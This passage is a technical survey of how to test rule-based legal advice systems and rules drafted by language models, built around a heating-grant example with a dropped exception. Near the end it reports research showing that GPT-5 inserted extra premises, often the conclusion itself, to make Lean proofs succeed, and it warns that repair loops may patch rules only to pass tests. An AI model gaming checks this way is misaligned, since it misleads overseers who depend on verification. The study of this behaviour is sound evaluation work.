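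Testers should take the list of conditions from the statute. Suppose the engineer forgot clause 2 and the tester copied the conditions from the program. The tests would then cover only age, disability allowance and income, and the system would answer all eight combinations correctly.

### What a clean random sample proves

An agency may also test the system on a random sample of real claims, which allows an estimate for all claimants. Zualkernan and Lin (1993), in *An Analysis of Output-Based Partition Testing for Heuristic Classification Expert Systems*, give the chance that n random cases include at least one wrong answer. If θ is the share of all cases that the system gets wrong, the chance is:

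```
1 − (1 − θ)^n
```

If a system were wrong in 1 per cent of all cases, a random sample of 300 would include at least one error about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). So if the system answers all 300 correctly, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 1 per cent. For any sample without errors, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. For a benefit with a million claimants, an error rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 10,000 wrong answers.

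The bound also doesn't show who receives the wrong answers. Suppose that one claimant in 10,000 is in Ruth's position, with a long stay in a care home and a home to return to. Among a million claimants there would be about 100 such people, and the system would refuse them all. The chance that 300 random claims include at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent, so if the dropped exception is its only fault, the system will pass the test 97 times out of 100. The agency would need about 30,000 random claims for a 95 per cent chance of including someone like Ruth, but a single case written to test the exception would expose the fault.

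Zualkernan and Lin nevertheless found little benefit in choosing cases by category. They simulated programs with up to 100 input categories, whose sizes and failure rates varied at random. Taking the same number of cases from each category raised the chance of finding at least one failure by at most about 7 per cent over random sampling. This advantage disappeared with more than about 23 categories, or more than five cases from each. They also tried sampling in proportion to the failures in each category, which real testers would not know in advance. This exposed up to 47 per cent more failures but reached fewer of the faulty categories.

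These simulated programs were very faulty. Even in the mildest setting, they failed on a third of the cases in the average category, so random cases found failures quickly. In a legal advice system that is nearly ready for release, errors are more likely to be rare and confined to one group of people. Testing one case from every category is then far more useful than testing the same number of random cases.

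### Reference answers and the MYCIN evaluation

Ideally, testers would compare the system's answers with ones that nobody disputes. In law, court decisions on the same provision come closest, but there are few of these for a new benefit. Preece describes two alternatives. Testers can treat the opinion of an expert, or the consensus of a group, as correct, or they can have a separate group of experts compare human and machine answers without knowing which is which.

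The best-known blinded comparison is the evaluation of MYCIN, the Stanford program that diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. The team chose ten patients with meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each. One came from MYCIN, five from specialists on Stanford's faculty, and three from less experienced doctors and a student, and one was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from elsewhere then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them. In results published in 1979, they judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five faculty specialists.

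The blinding kept the judges' opinions of computers out of the scores. The experts often disagreed, since even the highest-rated prescriptions failed to satisfy a judge about a third of the time. But ten patients is a very small sample. The team made sure to include all four varieties of meningitis, but Zualkernan and Lin calculate that taking one case of each would have raised the chance of finding a failure by only 2 to 7 per cent over random choice. According to Preece, the early evaluations of both MYCIN and XCON, a program that configured computer orders, missed flaws that mattered once people tried to use the programs. The XCON tests covered too few kinds of order, and nobody had tried MYCIN in the field.

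Once the testers have reference answers, the obvious score is the share of cases in which the system agrees with them. For a system that refuses by default, this figure is flattering. A program that refuses everyone would get 23 of the 32 heating-grant combinations right, or 72 per cent. Preece describes a better measure, kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
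```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the program that refuses everyone. The version with the dropped exception agrees with the reference answers in 29 of the 32 cases, or 91 per cent, and has a kappa of 0.74. Testers cannot tell from either number that all three errors affect people who kept their home during a long stay in care, or that the system is wrong about every such person who should qualify. They therefore need to report results for each condition as well as a total.

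### The five steps of Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel

Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel (2002), in *A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, developed the blinded comparison into a general procedure:

1. A program generates the test cases.
2. Experts and the system answer them, and the experts rate all the answers anonymously.
3. The testers evaluate the ratings and identify errors.
4. They assess how valid the system is.
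5. They correct the rules and, if necessary, start again.

The MYCIN team used different people to write prescriptions and to judge them. Knauf and colleagues use one panel for both tasks, and they estimate how competent each expert is on each case.

The first step was tried on the Ornithologist, a system with 71 rules that identifies 65 kinds of bird. It has 35,108,736,000 possible combinations of inputs. To shorten the list of combinations to test, a program finds the values at which a rule's result changes. It takes each of these values, along with one slightly below and one slightly above, combines them across the inputs, and removes combinations that test nothing new. This left 1,380 cases, of which 317 identify a bird and 1,063 lead to no conclusion.

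For the heating grant, the same program would include an income of exactly £20,000, which would expose the boundary error. However, it takes the conditions for its cases from the rules, so if R3 is missing its "unless" clause, none of the cases will include whether the person keeps a home. An expert told only that a woman of 81 has £14,000 a year and has spent 42 days in a care home cannot give a definite answer, and might agree with the refusal.

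If the list is still too long for the experts, the testers rank criteria such as how critical or costly each conclusion is. The program then keeps more cases for high-scoring conclusions and favours cases close to a borderline. Choosing these scores for a benefits system would be a policy decision. If the testers regard wrong awards as much more serious than wrong refusals, the program will keep fewer cases like Ruth's.

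To test the method, the team made 36 versions of the Ornithologist with one planted error each, according to *Validating Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Gonzalez and Jantke, 1999). The unchanged system's answers served as the expert's, so they were correct by definition. The 317 cases exposed 26 of the errors. Exposing nine of the other ten required only small changes to how the program generated cases. The last was an omission, which the 1999 paper describes as undetectable by this method. The 2002 article concludes that testers must also include the 1,063 cases without a conclusion.

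If a system refuses by default and its engineer forgets R1, a pensioner without a disability allowance matches no rule and is refused. Testers who discard the cases in which no rule reaches a conclusion will discard the ones that could reveal the missing rule.

### Weighting the experts

In the second step, every expert answers every case and may reply "unknown". The testers mix these answers with the system's and remove the names. Each expert then rates every answer as correct (1) or incorrect (0), including their own, and records whether they are sure (1) or unsure (0). Knauf and colleagues estimate an expert's competence on a case as the average of five numbers between 0 and 1:

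- self-assessment, which is lower if the expert admits to not knowing
- certainty, the share of other people's answers that the expert rated with confidence
- consistency, whether the expert rated their own answer as correct
- stability, whether they were sure of that rating
- the ratings that the other experts gave to this expert's answer

Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, define the validity of the system's answer to a case as a weighted average. For each expert, k is the competence, c is how sure the expert is about the system's answer, and r is the rating:

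```
validity = sum of (k × c × r) / sum of (k × c)
```

For example, suppose the exception was dropped from the system, so it refuses Ruth. Experts A and B answer that she qualifies, while C overlooks the exception and answers that she does not. All three are sure, and none changes their mind. A and B each score 1 on the first four components and 0.5 on the last, because one colleague agrees and the other does not. Each has a competence of 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. C scores 1 on the first four but 0 on the last, which gives 0.8. The validity of the system's refusal is 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8) = 0.31.

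Without weights, the result would be one vote in three, or 0.33, so the formula changes little here. Four of the five components depend on the expert's own behaviour, and a confident expert who is wrong scores well on all four. If A and B had overlooked the exception and only C had noticed it, the wrong refusal would have a validity of 0.69, and C, who read the law correctly, would have the lowest competence score on the panel.

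Mixing the answers anonymously is more useful than the weights. When C sees the answer "qualifies" in the list, C may go back to clause 2 and notice the "unless". If C then rates the refusal as incorrect, its validity falls to 0. This works only when at least one person has given the right answer. Questions with two possible answers also give the experts less to compare than ten different prescriptions did.

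The validity of the whole system is the average over all the cases, and the system passes if that average reaches a minimum set by the testers. With perfect experts, the version with the dropped exception would average 29/32, or 0.91, and would pass if the minimum were 0.9. Knauf and colleagues also calculate separate averages for each conclusion and each rule, which better show where the errors are.

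In the last step, they look for "guilty" rules, whose conclusions the experts rated lower than some other answer. A program then replaces a guilty rule's conclusion or builds new conditions for it from the cases. In a legal expert system, a rule built this way would not be based on any provision, so an engineer should use the result only to decide which provision to reread. The method also finds no guilty rule when a refusal comes from the default, as Ruth's does, because no rule concluded that she does not qualify.

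Knauf and colleagues estimated the cost for a panel of three experts, assuming they could cut the 1,380 bird cases to 345. Each expert would need about a week to answer these and another week to rate the answers. The experts' pay would account for $24,000 of the $25,800 total.

### Tests that need no expert answer

Because experts cost so much, testers also look for errors without asking them for reference answers. If two teams have each written a program from the same statute, testers can run both on the same cases and compare the results. If only one team has dropped the exception in the heating grant, the programs will give different answers for three of the 32 combinations, and a lawyer has to decide only those three. A computer can compare answers for millions of cases, which makes rare circumstances much easier to cover.

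When the programs agree, both may still be wrong, or the cases may not include one that would reveal the error. The Catala team found OpenFisca's missing exception by reading the code, after its comparison with the official simulator had shown no difference. Separate teams can also make the same mistake, as several did in Escher and colleagues' bankruptcy study when they read the list of debts as one chain.

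Preece describes a variant that takes less work, in which the second program is used only for testing and is simpler than the system itself. This program has to contain the knowledge of different experts, or it would repeat the system's omissions, and somebody has to check it too. ScriptGen, a program for testing the cancer treatment system ONCOCIN, contained its own knowledge of the treatment protocols and used it to generate realistic series of patient visits. The researchers planted ten errors in ONCOCIN, and ScriptGen's cases exposed five of them.

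Tests can miss an error because a redundant rule hides it. If the heating grant has two copies of R1 and one wrongly requires an age of 67, the other still gives a 66-year-old the right answer. The fault appears only when somebody deletes the correct copy as unnecessary. Preece therefore recommends checking for anomalies before using ScriptGen.

Testers can also use metamorphic testing, which doesn't require a second program. It checks whether the answers to related cases compare as they should, so nobody needs to know the right answer to any of them. For the heating grant, a rise in household income should never turn a refusal into an award, and keeping a home should never turn an award into a refusal.

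Comparing two cases that should get the same answer can expose the misworded question "What is your income?" Suppose a husband and wife are both over 65 and have pensions of £21,000 and £9,000. The statute counts household income, so the answer should be the same whichever of them applies. But the system awards the grant when the wife enters her £9,000 and refuses it when the husband enters his £21,000. At least one answer must be wrong, and the tester can tell this without adding up the couple's income. The tester has to enter the cases through the screen, because the rules are correct and the error is in the question.

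Saeid Tizpaz-Niari and other researchers used metamorphic testing on open-source software for US tax returns. With help from tax experts, they used the tax authority's publications on credits for low earners, children and education to work out how the results for similar taxpayers should relate. They found that the software gave unreliable results when the amount on a return was close to zero, and that updated versions were missing some eligibility conditions.

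The relations also miss some errors. If the system omits the exception, keeping a home makes no difference to its answer, so keeping a home never turns an award into a refusal and the test passes. To catch the error, the tester would have to require that keeping a home turns a refusal into an award for someone in Ruth's position, which would mean already knowing the reference answer.

### How many planted faults testing finds

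Researchers have planted faults in expert systems to compare testing with the automatic checks. In *Comparative evaluation of expert system testing methods*, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai tried several approaches on a system that diagnoses problems in chip manufacturing. The simple rule checker performed poorly, while manual testing was laborious but much more effective. However, the system had only 41 rules, and Preece, Talbot and Vignollet point out in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* that testers could run every possible case, which is impossible for most real systems.

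Their own experiment at the University of Savoie used a 207-rule system for monitoring satellite batteries. Three people each planted about 25 faults in a separate copy, 77 in total, and the researchers then tried three tools independently. The original version again supplied the reference answers. The table shows the results for some types of fault:

| Type of fault | Planted | Consistency checker | Test cases | Completeness checker | Found by at least one |
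|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value for an attribute | 14 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Missing, extra or wrong condition | 13 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted rule | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All types | 77 | 30 | 25 | 26 | 55 |

The tools found different faults, so together they found many more than any one did alone. Ten faults were found only through test cases. Testing was the best method for finding faults in the conditions of a rule, including the dropped exception. It found only one of the ten wrong numbers because the tool chose values at random and did not test borderline values.

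The test cases exposed none of the six deleted rules, partly because the largest set had only 38 cases and was meant to use 46 per cent of the rules. The researchers also ignored any difference that showed only that a rule was missing, because real testers would not have a perfect copy to compare with. In one of the three faulty versions, the largest set found fewer faults than a set of 29 cases.

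Testing also took the most time. For each faulty version, a person spent two days analysing the test results, compared with four hours for the completeness checker and two hours for the consistency checker. A wrong answer shows that a fault exists, but the rule responsible may be several steps back in the chain.

In both this experiment and the Ornithologist study, a correct version of the system supplied every reference answer, so the detection rates don't account for the errors that human experts make in their answers. A project testing a new system has no correct version to compare against.

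### When expert and encoder make the same mistake

Suppose the project lawyer believes that "does not exceed £20,000" means "less than £20,000". The engineer writes the rule accordingly, and the same lawyer supplies the reference answers. When the testers add a household with exactly £20,000, the system refuses the grant, which matches the reference answer, so the test passes. More cases at the same income would also pass, and the testers would become more confident in a wrong rule.

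In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025), 14 participants encoded seven texts from Italian law, exchanged their work and corrected it. They then encoded scenarios to test the rules, and other people ran the tests. The average error rate was 6 per cent. Cristani and colleagues think the rate was low partly because the same people encoded both the law and the scenarios, and they expect it to rise with separate groups. They had also selected the participants from 30 people, keeping only those who did well in a trial, so the rate does not represent ordinary encoders.

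One of their examples shows another way a test can confirm a mistake. Italian law prescribes life imprisonment for homicide with premeditation or by poison. In the scenario, Mario buys arsenic and poisons his brother Alberto after years of abuse. The encoder wrote a rule for the scenario under which these facts amount to premeditation. A court would have to consider whether Mario planned the killing, but the encoder had already answered that question before the system ran. The test can show only that the system applies the penalty once someone has found premeditation.

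The same thing happens if a tester describes Ruth's case by answering "yes" to "keeps a home to which she intends to return". A better test case would give the ordinary facts, for example that she still pays rent on her flat but her daughter has begun to sell the furniture. The expert and the person entering the facts then have to interpret them separately, and if they disagree, the question on the screen leaves too much open.

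To reduce the risk of a shared mistake, the experts who supply reference answers should not have helped to write the rules or seen them. They should answer from the statute before the system runs and cite the provision they relied on, so that another lawyer can check the answer. For example, if an expert says that a household with exactly £20,000 does not qualify and cites clause 1(b), the other lawyer can compare that answer with the clause's words "does not exceed".

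Testing with cases that experts have answered takes a lot of work. Cristani and colleagues estimate that encoding the Italian Criminal Code would take 485 hours, and that finding scenarios, encoding them and running the tests would take another 2,328. A project that doesn't have time to test the whole statute this way could start with cases involving exceptions and borderline amounts.

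## Rules drafted and checked by language models

A language model can draft rules from a long document in minutes, far faster than a person can, so some developers now have a model read the source text and propose rules. A solver or rule engine then applies the rules to the facts of each case, and people or other models check the result.

*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) presents a system in which several instances of a language model, called agents, draft and check rules for US tax law. One agent extracts legal concepts such as "taxpayer" and "income", another writes conditional rules, and a third merges their work. A validation agent checks the merged rules for internal consistency, and a further agent writes a program for the tax calculation. When the system gets a training case wrong, a judge agent decides whether the fault is in the rules or the program and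 sends the faulty part back for repair. This repeats until every training case comes out right. For a new taxpayer, a model turns the case description into facts, and a constraint solver applies the rules to them.

Models that got 18.8 per cent of tax calculations right on their own averaged 76.4 per cent with this system. Although the system had passed every training case, it still got almost a quarter of the answers wrong. Some of these errors may come from misread facts instead of wrong rules. Lawyers can inspect the rules, but no step in the loop requires anyone to compare them with the statute.

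### Exact execution of inexact rules

In *Confidently Wrong*, Aethis, a company that develops an engine for deciding eligibility, separates three sources of error. The software may miss part of the source text, the model may turn the text into wrong rules, and the engine may apply the rules wrongly. Aethis's solver removes only the last of these, and if a rule is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer every time.

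The engine matched the expected answers in all 225 scenarios of Aethis's benchmark, as it should have, because Aethis had loaded it with reference rules. A single formula supplied the expected answers for 56 of the scenarios, so a match there means that two statements of the rules agree. The result shows that the engine executes rules exactly, but it is no evidence that a model's draft would match the law.

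In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) measured both how accurately a model drafted access-control rules and how accurately a program applied them. Such rules determine who may do what with a record, for example that doctors may read patient files. The model drafted them from 714 sentences in the requirements documents of health-record, course-registration and conference systems. The team loaded the rules into the reference program of NIST, the US standards agency, and sent it 390 access requests. Every decision followed the rules. But the model had misread 31 of the 714 sentences, and the program applied the resulting rules as exactly as the others.

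Forcing the drafts into a fixed format prevented visible failures but left plausible, wrong drafts in place. Without the format, 32 of the 714 drafts would not compile into a working policy. With it, they all did, but the share that exactly matched a human annotator's rules rose only from 44.1 to 44.5 per cent. Exact match is a strict measure, because a sentence often has several correct encodings, and Habib and colleagues judged 95.7 per cent of the drafts faithful to their sentences.

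Moving the rules into the program that runs them can also change their meaning. NIST's program cannot check a condition such as "after registration closes", so the ordinary export granted conditional permissions at all times. As a result, 98 of the 715 permissions gave users more access than the policy allowed. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves conditional permissions out and lists them for another program to check.

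### Laura, Dave and the wrong duty

A small experiment shows how easily a reader approves a wrong draft. Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate four English statements into formal rules in Wolfram Language, a programming language for symbolic calculation. The study appeared in August 2026 but used the ChatGPT-4 version of 11 January 2024.

| Statement | What the translation did |
|---|---|
| Those who are not wearing a tie or are blond ought to leave the room | ordered everyone to leave |
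| Every man is obliged to run | worked, but treated anyone entered as a man |
| If a manager is obliged to perform an action, his secretary must write it in his agenda | imposed the duty even if the "manager" was not one |
| A satellite must be more than 200 km from the International Space Station | measured distance along the Earth's surface, ignoring altitude |

Three of the four translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong norm. Wiles accepted all three at the time and noticed the errors only while preparing the paper.

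The rule about the secretary was GPT-4's third attempt. In the notation used for the heating grant, with `m` for the manager, `s` for the secretary and `a` for the action, it amounts to this:

```
m is obliged to do a
  if a is "attend meeting", "review reports" or "conduct evaluation"

s must write a in the agenda
  if m is obliged to do a
```

The upper rule has no condition on `m`, so anyone at all counts as obliged to review reports. GPT-4 had written a definition of "manager", but neither rule uses it. Nothing requires `s` to be the secretary of `m` either. GPT-4 also wrote three tests, with the expected result in a comment beside each:

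| Test | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| John must attend a meeting; his secretary is Alice | Alice must record it | Alice must record it |
| Mike must sign documents; his secretary is Sarah | no duty | no duty |
| Dave must review reports; his secretary is Laura | no duty, because Dave is not a manager | Laura must record it |

The last row contradicts itself, but Wiles recorded the output and moved on. Two simple automatic checks would have caught the error. If GPT-4 had written the expected results in the tests instead of in comments, the program would have reported the mismatch. An integrity check like COVER's, which lists items that no rule uses, would have reported the unused definition of "manager".

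The tests for the tie rule were misleading in another way. Three of the four people in them were supposed to leave the room, so a program that ordered everyone out gave three right answers. Its one mistake was ordering out Alice, who wore a tie and was not blond.

Four statements, each tried once in a single session and assessed by one judge, are not enough to establish an error rate. Wiles found that GPT-4 corrected its drafts within two or three rounds once it was told what was wrong, and expects newer models to translate better. The recommended approach is for the model to write candidate rules and for people to check the tests and then run them on those rules.

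### Drafts from 2026 models

Habib and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model with freely available weights that runs on two consumer graphics cards. It made errors on 31 sentences (4.3 per cent), and another 133 drafts had minor problems, such as a name that was slightly too general. The team's previous system, which combined several commercial models, made 70 errors on the same sentences. The strongest commercial models may do better than either. The sentences are mostly short and self-contained, though, and a statute with exceptions spread over several sections is harder.

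In 18 of the 31 errors, the model failed to record a permission or duty. In one sentence, a health worker "is presented with" a list of conflicting appointments, which gives that person permission to view it. A draft that records only that the list belongs to the system omits this permission. In seven other errors, a duty had the wrong trigger, and in four the draft omitted a condition.

Claude, Anthropic's model, has drafted rules for checking railway data, such as the positions of the devices that send signals to passing trains. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) reports 82 rules, 22 from clauses of the European signalling standard and 60 from engineering practice. Some drafts were plausible but wrong, for example confusing a position measured from the start of a track segment with a position along the whole network. Lecomte and Germain think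 the solver catches formal errors, while a human reviewer catches rules that quietly depart from the standard. The company requires that reviewer to be someone other than the rule's designer. Lecomte and Germain plan to publish how many drafts the reviewers rejected.

Their solver also reports when a rule had nothing to check. On a data set with planted faults, 42 rules gave 28 passes, seven violations that all matched planted faults, and seven results of "none", because the data contained no relevant item. Counting the "none" results as passes would have overstated what the test covered. A benefits system can make the same distinction by listing the rules that no test case has used.

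### Turning the rules back into English

Back-translation restates a formal rule in ordinary language so that someone, or another model, can compare it with the source sentence. Habib and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. *Write.* A fixed template turns each rule into an English sentence, including any condition.
2. *Judge.* A separate call to a language model compares this sentence with the source sentence. The judge also receives the two preceding sentences, but only to work out what words like "he" refer to. It returns a verdict on whether the source sentence supports the rule and a one-line reason.
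3. *Flag.* If the verdict is a mismatch, a person reviews the rule and corrects or keeps it.

The judge does not receive the formal rules or the instructions given to the drafting model. Suppose a sentence lets a user view a patient's identifier, but the rule drafted from it gives access to the whole patient record. The rule is well formed, so it passes structural checks, but the judge can compare "patient record" with "identifier" directly.

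To measure the method, the team planted errors in rules from their earlier system:

| Planted error | Number planted | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Broader resource than the sentence names | 120 | 109 |
| Unrelated resource | 120 | 118 |
| Wrong person or role | 120 | 114 |
| Wrong action | 120 | 104 |
| Permission and prohibition swapped | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong response to an event | 50 | 50 |
| All | 650 | 615 (94.6%) |

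Structural checks had found only 11 of the 120 broader-resource errors. The judge wrongly flagged only 14 of 610 correct permissions and 2 of 23 correct prohibitions. It also flagged 15 of 58 duties marked as correct, but many of those 15 seem to contain real mistakes that the team had missed.

Planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. In the five kinds that the team added to the original broader-resource test, a wrong name shared no word with the right one and did not appear in the sentence. The team therefore also ran the check on the 1,148 rules that Qwen3.8-27B had drafted. The check flagged 75 of the 714 sentences and missed five errors. Of the flagged sentences, 26 contained errors, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct.

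Most of the errors it found were lost permissions and duties. The judge could do little about those, because a rule missing from the draft can't be restated and compared. Simple checks without a model caught most of them, for example by looking for words such as "can" or "must" in sentences where the draft recorded no permission or duty.

The method did worst with dropped conditions. The drafts had four such errors, and the check missed three of them. None of the six kinds of planted error involved a dropped condition, so the figure of 94.6 per cent does not cover the fault that matters most for exceptions in legislation. For the heating grant, back-translating R3 without its "unless" clause gives:

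> A person who has lived in a care home for more than 28 days does not qualify.

Clause 2 begins with exactly these words, so a judge asked whether the clause supports the rule could reasonably answer yes. Asking whether the rule includes every condition in the clause would be more likely to expose the missing condition. Habib and colleagues also conclude that finding these errors requires comparing the conditions themselves.

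Legislation would make the comparison harder still. The judge is given one sentence and its two neighbours, whereas the British Nationality Act defines who counts as a father dozens of sections after the rule that depends on it. The count of errors is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers marked the drafts themselves, with help from a language model, and a draft counts as correct if they missed its errors.

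### Expert-written tests as the main gate

Aethis uses language models to draft rules and score them, but treats the scores only as a measure of consistency with the scoring model's own criteria. Its main safeguard is a set of cases written by subject experts, each with an expected outcome, which the rules must pass before release. The cases include ordinary applicants, borderline ones and corner cases that test exceptions. Having people read the rules is optional.

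This choice makes sense because the engine can rerun all the cases whenever a model redrafts the rules, which reveals any case that the new version breaks. Reading the rules is also an unreliable way to check them, at least for beginners like the law students who reviewed Catala code.

The weakness is that a wrong rule passes if none of the cases exposes it. One of Aethis's benchmarks uses an invented law on spacecraft crews, which shows how this can happen. An applicant meets the flight-readiness requirement in one of these ways:

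```
correct      A  or  (B and not C)  or  D

misread      A  or  (B and (not C or D))

A  has 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence
B  is aged 60 or over
C  is going on an orbital mission
D  has 1,000 or more flight hours
```

The law always exempts veterans with 1,000 hours. The misread version moves one bracket, so it exempts only veterans aged 60 or over. Several models made this mistake when Aethis asked them to decide cases directly in March 2026. Most of the errors had disappeared by April, although the models kept the same names. The two versions agree in 14 of the 16 combinations of the four conditions and differ only for veterans under 60 who have no licence. If the only veteran in the test cases is 65, both versions pass the tests.

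*Confidently Wrong* acknowledges that the tests are only as good as the situations they include, and that nobody independent has compared the generated rules with authoritative interpretations of the law. It leaves open whether a wrong rule could pass the tests by coincidence. The same solicitor, who is affiliated with Aethis, wrote the scenarios and validated the formal rules for the immigration part of the benchmark. Aethis lists independent legal review of the expected answers as low-priority future work.

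Aethis returns failed tests to the drafting model for repair, as do Sadowski and Chudziak. Suppose the heating-grant rules lack the exception, and a test shows that they wrongly refuse Ruth, who has spent 42 days in a care home. The model could restore the "unless" clause or change "more than 28 days" to "more than 42 days". Either change makes Ruth's test pass, but the second would also give the grant to someone who gave up their home and has been in care for 35 days. A project should therefore keep some of the expert's cases out of the repair loop and use them only at the end.

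*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports a similar kind of repair. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic puzzles into the proof-checking language Lean and then tried to prove the conclusions. When the models did both steps at once, there was no sign that they systematically distorted the translation to make a proof work. When the translation was already fixed and GPT-5 had to supply the proof separately, it added a new premise in 107 of 909 attempts, most often the conclusion itself. Comparing the two versions exposed these additions.

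DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to find. One puzzle has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most at the last summer Olympics, but omits the fact that Tokyo hosted those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already mentioned the last Olympics, which made the proof trivial and the answer correct. Another language model, acting as judge, did not detect the error, and checking only the final answer would not have revealed it.

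### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a version of this process to companies whose chatbots answer questions about rules, such as a firm's terms for parental leave. The software compares a chatbot's answer with a set of formal rules, which AWS calls a policy. According to AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, customers upload a document of up to 50,000 characters, and the software extracts variables and if-then rules from it. The software also lists unused variables and conflicting rules, and produces a "fidelity report" with a coverage score for the document and an accuracy score for each rule.

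AWS recommends showing part of this report to the experts who wrote the document, so that they can check the policy without reading formal logic. That part lists each statement the software extracted from the document and the number of rules linked to it. As in any coverage table, an exception missing from the rules shows up as a zero only if the software has listed it as a separate statement.

For legal language, AWS suggests having a language model rewrite the text as if-then rules before the upload, and tells customers to review the result against the original. The software then measures coverage against the rewritten text, so losing a condition in the rewriting does not lower the score. A boundary can also shift easily, as examples in the AWS guide show. The sample policy gives parental leave to full-time employees with "at least 12 months" of service, but the example of a well-formed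 rule requires more than 12. AWS does not present the rule as a translation of the sentence, but a hurried reader could take it for one.

AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes how experts check the rules by judging situations that the rules allow. The software generates these situations and shows the ones most likely to be wrong first. In AWS's example, an employee with three months' service is eligible for parental leave. The rules would allow this if they grant leave after 12 months but don't exclude employees with less service. The expert gives the situation a thumbs down and explains why. The software then proposes a change to the rules, which the customer can accept.

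Reviewing these situations is a good way for the expert to find out what the rules permit without reading a formula. But like the cases that Knauf and colleagues generate, the situations contain only the variables in the rules, so they cannot show the expert an exception that the software never extracted. A thumbs up also records only that the situation is possible, not that the rules always give that result.

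A second kind of test checks whether the software translates users' words correctly, for example turning "2 years" into 24 months instead of 2. Several models translate each exchange, and if too few agree, the software returns "translation ambiguous" instead of a verdict. A verdict of "valid" applies only to the claims that the models translated.

AWS's best-known figure for the product, "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs", concerns these verdicts. It appears in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and AWS was still quoting 99 per cent in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The figure measures how well the software recognises correct chatbot answers, given a policy, and not how many of the extracted rules match their source. "Up to" makes it a best result, not an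 average, and the figure does not show how often the software accepts a wrong answer. If a policy for the heating grant excludes everyone with more than 28 days in care, the software will mark a chatbot's refusal of Ruth "valid", citing the rule as proof, and mark a correct award "invalid".

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results "depends on how well a policy is defined" and introduces ways to improve a policy with less manual effort.

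### Cheaper checks and shared blind spots

The arguments for letting models check rules are cost and thoroughness. Habib and colleagues' back-translation check went through all 1,148 rules in about three minutes on one server, so a project can repeat it after every change. Few agencies could afford to have a lawyer compare every rule with its sentence that often. After the check, people had to read only 75 sentences instead of 714. Correcting every error among those 75 would have cut the share of misread sentences from 4.3 to 0.7 per cent.

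The main concern is that the drafter and the checker may misread the law in the same way. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes software that writes tests from the same document as the rules. A company can now produce both in minutes without involving a lawyer. If the tests and the rules share a misreading, the rules will pass. The same thing happens when the lawyer who interpreted a provision also writes the reference answers.

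Using a different model as the checker helped little when Habib and colleagues repeated their check with gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer. It found 24 of the 31 errors, compared with 26 for Qwen3.8-27B judging its own drafts. Of the five errors that Qwen3.8-27B had missed, gpt-oss-20b found only one. All five were well-formed rules that stayed close to the wording of the source sentence, which probably makes them hard for any person or model to spot. Five errors are too few to be sure, but they suggest that the errors were missed more because of the drafts themselves than because of one model's habits.

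Changing the kind of check made more difference. The simple word checks found lost permissions that the judge could not detect. Another approach is to compare several drafts of the same sentence, much as *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* compares sets of rules. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) proposes using a solver to test whether the drafts are equivalent. One draft of clause 2 might count only an unbroken stay of more than 28 days, while another might add separate stays together. The solver would return a case where they differ, such as a person who spent 20 days in care, went home for a week and came back for 15 days. A lawyer can then decide which reading is right. With only one draft, that choice would have gone unnoticed. If every draft contains the same misreading, the solver finds no difference.

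The plain-language version of a rule needs care for the same reason. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the method behind Amazon's checks stores each formal rule with a plain-language equivalent. An expert who approves the plain-language version has approved the formal rule only if the two match. In the test with Dave, GPT-4 wrote a correct comment but incorrect code. Habib and colleagues avoid this problem by generating the English from the rule with a fixed template, so a fault in the rule also appears in the English.

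People still have to look at rules that no check has flagged. In the access-control study, five of the 639 sentences that raised no flag contained errors. A reviewer who read 60 of the 639 at random would have about a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five. Since three of the five had lost a condition, the reviewer would do better to read the sentences containing words such as "if", "after", "unless" and "except", and compare each condition with the rule.

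## Public advice tools: the questions they ask and the answers they give

Correct rules give a wrong answer when the user supplies the wrong fact. The heating-grant version with the misworded question asks "What is your income?", so Fatima enters her own £9,000 instead of the couple's £27,000 and receives a grant that the law denies her. A lawyer can't find this error by reading R4, and an automatic check of the rules can't detect it either. Testers can find it only if they enter their test cases through the screen.

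A public tool therefore needs checks on the layer between the rules and the user. The wording of a question affects which fact the user reports. Question order and branching matter too, because most tools use early answers to decide which later questions to skip. Suppose the heating-grant tool begins its care-home questions with "Do you live in a care home?" George is 79, has given up his flat, and has spent 35 days in a care home while he looks for somewhere else to live. He thinks of the stay as temporary and answers no. The tool skips the question about how many days he has been there and awards the grant, although clause 2 excludes him.

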